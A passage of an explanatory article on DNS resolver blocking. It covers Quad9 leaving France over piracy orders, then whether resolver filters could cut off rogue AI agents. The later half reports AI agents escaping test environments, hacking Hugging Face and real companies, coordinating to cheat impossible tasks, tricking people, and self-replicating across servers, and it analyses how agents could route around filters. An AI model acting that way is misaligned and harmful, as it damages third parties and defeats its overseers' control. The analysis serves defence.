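Quad9 blocked none of them. By October the list had grown to 58 domains, and beIN returned to ask for €10,000 per domain per day, or €580,000 a day in total. Van der Sar reports in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Rejects French Piracy Blocks, Weighs Exit* that Quad9 believed that if it lost, it would have to block the domains for users who appeared to be in France, block them for everyone, or stop serving France.

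On 21 October the court ordered Quad9 to apply the blocks or pay €1,000 a day until 14 November, when the tennis season ended. Van der Sar reports in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty* that the court expected a reasonable effort and found that Quad9 had chosen to make none. Quad9 put the total at €24,000, plus legal costs. It could probably have survived that, but it faced about 20 other French cases and said it couldn't survive the penalties they might bring. It announced its withdrawal from France the day after the order, while an appeal was still pending.

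Other companies had done much less than the broadcasters wanted and still escaped penalties. Cloudflare blocks pirate sites in its content delivery network rather than at its resolver, so it can act only on sites that use that network. In September the court accepted this and refused Canal+'s request for penalties of €50,000 per site per day, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Keeps 1.1.1.1 Out of Piracy Blocking, Escapes Penalties In France* (2026). In October it refused beIN's requests against Cloudflare and several VPN services because they had blocked at least some of the domains. An imperfect block might therefore have spared Quad9 the penalty too.

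Quad9 stopped serving France at 9 a.m. on 24 November, ten days after the order that led to the penalty had expired. It chose that hour so that people who hadn't heard the news could get help during the working day. It now refuses every lookup that appears to come from France, returning error code 18 and a short note about the legal situation.

Those users lost their phishing and malware protection along with the rest of the service. Smith lists French networks that had sent traffic to Quad9, including the government's digital directorate, the national railway and hospitals in Marseille. Some of that traffic may have come from a few staff or visitors who had set their own devices to use Quad9, so the list doesn't show that these organisations depended on it.

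### Is blocking at a public resolver feasible and proportionate?

Canal+ argues that orders against internet providers achieve little if viewers can get around the blocks by changing one setting, so the orders must also cover the alternatives. The courts have largely agreed. In the April cases, the defendants objected to the cost and technical difficulty, but the court said they had offered no "quantified and verifiable" evidence. In the May order, the court noted that nobody had shown that limiting a block to France would be costly or impossible.

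The courts have the better argument on feasibility. Google already blocks names for French users only, and any common resolver software can load a list of 118 names. Compliance is still harder for a small operator than for Google, because processing orders from many countries takes lawyers and staff.

The case that the orders are proportionate is weaker. A viewer who loses one public resolver can switch to another, or use a VPN that the order doesn't name. Musset (2026), in *Piratage : Cloudflare dénonce une menace pour l'Internet ouvert*, reports Cloudflare's warning that the orders weaken essential services and could push other companies out of some markets. Mullin (2026), in *French Court's Site-Blocking Orders Drive Quad9 Out Of France*, calls Quad9's departure a predictable result of making infrastructure companies enforce copyright. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in avoiding the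 orders, but two resolvers have now left France, and both blocked phishing sites for their users. To justify that loss, rights holders would need to show that resolver blocking turns a significant number of pirate viewers into subscribers.

### Does a threat filter weaken Quad9's case?

Quad9 already blocks hundreds of millions of lookups a day to protect its users. In *Ce n'est qu'un au revoir, la France*, it acknowledges that it could satisfy the court by adding the domains beIN wants blocked to its threat list and blocking them on its unfiltered service too. But it has a single list for the whole world, so the French order would affect people in every other country. Quad9 says it can't block the domains for France alone because it keeps no record of its users and has no reliable way to tell where they are.

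The way Quad9 left France undermines the second part of that argument. Quad9 identifies French users with a database that links IP addresses to locations. Van der Sar reports in *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs* that Quad9 considers the data good but imperfect, so some people outside France lose service and some inside keep it. Quad9 could have used the same database to refuse only the 118 listed domains. It would have misidentified the same people, but those wrongly placed in France would have lost access to only those domains instead of the whole resolver.

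TorrentFreak asked why Quad9 preferred to leave. Quad9's chief technology officer, John Todd, replied that its mission is to protect users from harm and that it did not want to be "complicit in building the tools of censorship". Quad9 therefore objects mainly on principle, and inaccurate location data is a secondary concern.

People can choose whether to use the threat filter, since 9.9.9.9 has it and 9.9.9.10 does not, whereas a court-ordered block has to apply to both. The difference matters, even though an employee or a child may have had no say in which resolver their network uses. Someone who picks a phishing filter has asked for help avoiding phishing but hasn't agreed to lose a football stream. However, a court can accept this argument about what a resolver should block and still order the block.

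Giving up its threat filter wouldn't have protected Quad9 from the court orders. French law covers anyone able to help, and the court ordered Google and Cloudflare to block names even though neither filters threats at its main resolver address. The filter does make it harder for Quad9 to argue that compliance would cost too much, because it already has the equipment to block names. But it would still have to build a way to apply a blocklist to only one country.

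Quad9 has another reason to keep the two kinds of blocking separate. In *A Letter from the GM* (2025), it warned EU legislators that making resolvers enforce content rules could compromise a security service.

### The Sony case in Germany

Quad9 has won a similar dispute with Sony Music, which wanted it to stop resolving canna.to, a site with links to pirated music. A Hamburg court granted a preliminary injunction, and a Leipzig court then held Quad9 liable as a wrongdoer, reasoning that its resolver played a central role in the infringement. In 2023, under threat of a €10,000 fine, Quad9 blocked the site worldwide while it appealed.

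The Higher Regional Court in Dresden overturned the Leipzig ruling that December. According to Quad9, the court found that a resolver does not play a central role in publishing the music and has the same protection from liability as an internet access provider. It also found that Sony hadn't done enough to pursue the company hosting the site. Quad9 then removed the blocks.

None of these grounds depended on whether Quad9 could block a name or already blocked others, so its threat filter doesn't seem to have hurt it in Dresden. The victory was limited, though, because Quad9 accepts that a German court could still order a block as a last resort if a rights holder had tried and failed to stop the site's operator and its host. The orders under French sports law described here don't require rights holders to try those steps first, which helps explain why Quad9 could win in Germany and lose in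 France.

The German case also explains some of Quad9's distrust of location data. According to Quad9, German judges found that its attempt to block canna.to only for users in Germany wasn't good enough, and the appeal left that finding in place. The Paris court accepted partial efforts, which suggests that it would have been less strict.

### What 118 domains showed about the French blocks

The tennis list kept growing after the October ruling and reached 118 domains. TorrentFreak tested all of them through a French server on 28 October, while the order was in force, and again on 23 November, nine days after it expired:

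| Resolver | Blocked on 28 October | Blocked on 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 91 | 22 |
| NordVPN | 89 | 20 |
| Cloudflare | 0 | 0 |

In October, Google was blocking all 88 domains from the first four batches. The 27 domains it missed were all in the last batch of 30, which it had reported only two days earlier, so this looks like a delay rather than a refusal.

Nobody seemed to be removing names from the list while the court order was in force. Four of the 118 names no longer resolved anywhere, and another led to a notice that the US government had seized it, but Google kept blocking defunct names along with active ones.

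Most blocks ended when the order did. Of the 22 that remained at Google, 16 pointed to other notices, and the two that TorrentFreak checked came under different court orders. The other six were the domains in beIN's original order, which Google was still blocking for no clear reason. One of them was ap-live.top, which TorrentFreak had owned for a month. Google had released rktv.top, but one of Orange's resolvers still blocked it.

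The pirates had adapted in the meantime by changing IP addresses. In October, 74 of the domains had pointed to two addresses in Hong Kong, 13 to one and 61 to the other. A month later, the same 74 pointed to two new addresses, again split 13 and 61.

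## Whether resolver blocking could cut off AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing code or browsing the web, with little supervision. Suppose copies of an agent are running on rented or hacked machines, where its developer can't switch them off. The copies need a model to run on, a way to reach each other, money for computing and sometimes people to do things for them. Resolver operators could try to isolate them by blocking the domain names the copies use, as they would block parcel-fee.example.

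METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says such agents would be hard to stop partly because nobody has the authority to shut them down on every network they reach. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and rents new machines as it needs them, so taking down one machine achieves little.

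### How close agents have come

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, some of them got out of the test environment and onto the internet. According to OpenAI's August incident report, these models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, because many had impossible tasks. The models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them, but it didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July, a week after the main break-in.

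That disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broke into the systems of real organisations. None of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that two more of its models had escaped tests.

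These agents hacked and coordinated, but they didn't replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested replication by telling agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, but it had to copy a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

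The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each copy attacking the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Every target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences, and the researchers had paid for all the machines. The experiment therefore shows that a model can replicate when someone asks it to, but gives little evidence about whether one would do so unprompted or succeed against well-defended servers.

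The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. An agent that hacks a machine avoids those checks, so Air and colleagues' results make that finding less reassuring. None of these cases shows an agent that covered its own costs or survived its developer's attempts to shut it down. A self-sustaining population of agents is still hypothetical, but agents have now carried out several parts of that scenario separately.

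### Which needs a name filter could reach

None of these experiments and incident reports tested a filtering resolver against agents. The judgements in this table are inferences from how the DNS works and from what the agents did in 2026:

| Need | How an agent might meet it | Can a name filter stop it? | Who else can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | An AI company's online service | Only by blocking that service for everyone | The AI company |
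| A model | Its own copy of an open-weight model | No, because running it takes no lookups | Whoever controls the machine or its power |
| Contact with other agents | A domain registered for the purpose | Yes, once a blocklist includes it | The registrar or registry |
| Contact with other agents | An account on a mainstream platform | Only by blocking the platform for everyone | The platform |
| Contact with other agents | A connection that uses no domain name | No | Network operators and hosts |
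| Money and computing | Accounts with payment and cloud companies | Only by blocking those companies for everyone | The companies |
| People to help or deceive | Ordinary email and messaging | Only by blocking the service for everyone | The service |
| People to help or deceive | A website on its own domain | Yes, for people behind a filter | The registrar or the host |

An agent that depends on an AI company's service has to contact that company constantly. The company can close the agent's account without affecting other customers, which a resolver operator can't do. But the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment ran their own models and needed nothing from outside once the files had arrived. In a few runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. A filter could have stopped that download by blocking Hugging Face, but on most networks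 this would also have cut off developers who use the site every day.

OpenAI's agents communicated mainly through a package server, an internal machine that supplied them with software. They also sent commands to the hacked Hugging Face systems through a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, which those systems checked every five seconds. An analyst reading DNS logs would probably have found only the names of a company server and a popular website. To close these channels, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, all in the first hours of 20 July.

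In one case Anthropic describes, companies' ordinary checks hindered an agent. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which it took to be part of the exercise. It needed an email address to open an account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number. It tried several ways to raise money, and all of them failed. Then it found a free email provider that let it register, and published the package.

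PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. A resolver could not have stopped those downloads without blocking PyPI itself, so the registry was much better placed to act.

Money might be harder to cut off if the agent held cryptocurrency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) includes cryptocurrency wallets among the tools that agents nobody can shut down might have. A payment can enter a cryptocurrency's network through many different computers, so blocking a few domain names would make little difference. But to exchange the cryptocurrency or spend it on computing, the agent would often have to go through a company that could refuse.

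### One open route is enough

If a filter blocks 90% of lookups for phishing sites and its users tap 100 phishing links, it stops 90 of the visits. Each one is worth stopping, even though the other ten get through.

Isolating an agent is different, because one open route may be all it needs. If it has five independent routes and the defender blocks each with probability 0.9, then

```
chance of blocking all five = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
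```

In the other 41% of cases, the agent still has at least one route. The defender's chances fall quickly as the number of routes grows:

| Independent routes | Chance of blocking them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

To block all five routes 90% of the time, the defender would have to block each one with a probability of about 0.98. Extra copies of the agent make this harder. If ten copies run on ten unrelated networks with five routes each, and the defender blocks each route with a probability of 0.9, the chance of cutting off every copy is about 0.5%.

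Real routes are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the filter doesn't apply at all, perhaps because the machine uses another resolver. All five routes are then open together. If each route still has a 90% chance of being closed overall, the filter must close each one about 94.7% of the time when it does apply, and

```
chance of blocking all five = 0.95 × 0.947⁵ = 0.72
```

The result is higher than 59% because the failures tend to happen together, so fewer cases have any failure at all. If the five routes always open and close together, the chance of blocking them all is 90%. If no two are ever open at the same time, the chance falls to 50%, because each route is open in a different 10% of cases.

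Routes that share a weak point therefore help a defender who can find it. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on one package server, and their earlier message board disappeared when the company took that server offline on 5 July. But the agents could adapt, which a fixed probability doesn't capture. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July with a rebuilt server and tighter rules, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board on it. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them for the others, which gave them all a new route.

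All these figures also assume that a name filter has some chance of blocking each route. If one of the five uses no domain name, the filter cannot block it, so the chance of blocking all five is zero. Other controls would have to block that route.

### Who chooses the resolver

A company chooses the resolver on its managed network, and its firewall can block other resolvers. Those controls still work if an agent takes over one of the company's servers, as long as the firewall is a separate machine the agent doesn't control.

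A cloud provider usually supplies a default resolver, but its customers can generally use another. Filtering at the default resolver would help if an agent hacked a customer's server and left the settings alone, but it would do little against an agent that rented its own server. A provider's filter also covers only that provider's machines, and the chain of copies in Air and colleagues' experiment spanned three providers on three continents.

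On any other machine, whoever has administrator rights chooses the resolver. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B gained full administrator control of the target in 58% of the runs it didn't refuse, so a filter that depended on the target's own settings would have done little to stop it. The runs across the chain of rented machines did not test resolvers, because the researchers had stored each target's address on the attacking machine in advance.

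Resolver filtering is therefore least effective against an agent that fully controls its machine, which is the case that worries people most. It works much better for a company's own agents, which run on a network the company manages.

### Allowing only approved names

An allowlist lets a machine look up only approved names, so it doesn't depend on anyone discovering a bad domain first. An operator can build one from two response policy zones, with the zone of approved names first in the resolver's configuration:

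```
; first zone: approved names
packages.corp.example      CNAME  rpz-passthru.
api.model-host.example     CNAME  rpz-passthru.

; second zone: everything else
*                          CNAME  .
```

The wildcard in the second zone blocks every name except the two approved ones, which the first zone exempts. Both zones also need the usual SOA and NS records.

The BIND settings `break-dnssec yes` and `qname-wait-recurse no`, described earlier, matter more here than in an ordinary filter, because the resolver should neither return the true answer for an unapproved name nor send a query to the name's owner. The operator also needs a firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations.

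An allowlist suits machines with a narrow job, such as a server that runs one application, an agent that processes invoices or an environment for testing dangerous capabilities. It doesn't suit a research agent that has to browse widely, and few households would put up with it. It also stops applying to an agent that moves to someone else's machine. But if a company already keeps its ordinary servers behind an allowlist, an agent that hacks one of them will get less use out of it.

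An allowlist might have prevented some of the incidents Anthropic found. In one exercise, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. A resolver that answered only for names in the exercise would probably have kept the model from finding the real site by name. In another exercise, the model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. Scanning doesn't need names, so stopping it reliably would have required a firewall.

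An allowlist can fail if agents exploit a permitted service, as they did in OpenAI's case. The company's test machines were supposed to get software from an internal package server instead of the public internet, but agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet.

Approving a mainstream platform creates a similar problem, because an allowlist of domain names can't separate reading from writing. In May 2026, agents with supervised web access in another OpenAI experiment found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository there. A resolver that allows Hugging Face so that agents can download datasets also allows them to leave messages on it.

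OpenAI is now restricting its research machines to a small set of approved destinations. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached content for specific tasks. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and OpenAI has added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. These measures go well beyond the DNS, which is sensible because a single permitted service undid the earlier restrictions.

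### RAND on shutting down the DNS

A far more drastic proposal is to shut down the DNS for everyone. Vermeer (2025) considers this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. He looks at what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the DNS. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are based in the United States, so he thinks this might be easier than disrupting the routing of internet traffic.

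Vermeer writes that the plan would work only if three things were true:

- the United States could take control of all twelve operators;
- the AI depended on domain names to spread;
- copies of the root servers' data on other machines could not keep names working.

He considers the second especially doubtful because a capable AI could use stored DNS records or connect to IP addresses directly. In his words, "DNS is a solution to a human problem". Most lookups would fail after about a day, but people would immediately start losing services they need. Even if the plan worked, it would only contain the AI, and someone would still have to remove the AI from every machine it had reached.

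If losing the whole DNS might not stop such an AI, a filter on some resolvers can't be relied on to stop it either. However, Vermeer did not test his argument by experiment, and he assumes a very capable opponent. The agents in the 2026 incidents relied heavily on websites and cloud services that software normally finds by name, so losing the DNS would probably have disrupted them badly, at least for a while. This doesn't help a resolver operator much, because everyone else needs those names too.

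### Delay, detection and protecting people

Blocking a domain that agents have set up for themselves would force them to find another way to communicate. The delay could help if investigators were already closing accounts and cleaning up machines, but it would help less if the block came late. Each hop in Air and colleagues' chain took about 54 minutes, while adding a domain to a blocklist often takes a day or more.

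Researchers could measure the delay by repeating the experiment by Air and colleagues, who published their code, in a closed laboratory where machines have to find each other by name. Some runs would use an ordinary resolver, some a resolver with a blocklist and some a resolver with an allowlist. Comparing how many copies appeared, and how quickly, would give the first measurements of an effect that has so far only been inferred.

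Query logs can reveal an agent even when the filter doesn't stop it. For example, a payroll server that suddenly looks up a file-sharing site deserves attention. Unusual lookups are easiest to spot behind an allowlist, because a machine with a narrow job should rarely look up an unapproved domain. The logs wouldn't show connections that involve no lookup, and an agent that used only the machine's normal services might not stand out.

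Somebody also has to act on the warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. In Anthropic's cases, the two affected organisations that the company managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

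Logs can also help establish who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, found that attribution was a key need. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the hostname of OpenAI's package server, which in July helped confirm that the two companies were looking at the same incident. DNS logs record hostnames and the time of each lookup, though they can't show whether a person or an agent made it.

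The strongest case for filtering is that it can protect the people an agent targets. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. If an agent put such code on its own domain, a filter that listed the domain would keep people's computers from reaching it, just as it does against a human criminal, even if the agent had other routes to the internet.

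That protection could weaken if agents made sites cheaply enough to use a different domain for each victim, because one victim's report would then protect nobody else. Automatic scoring and allowlists would matter more.
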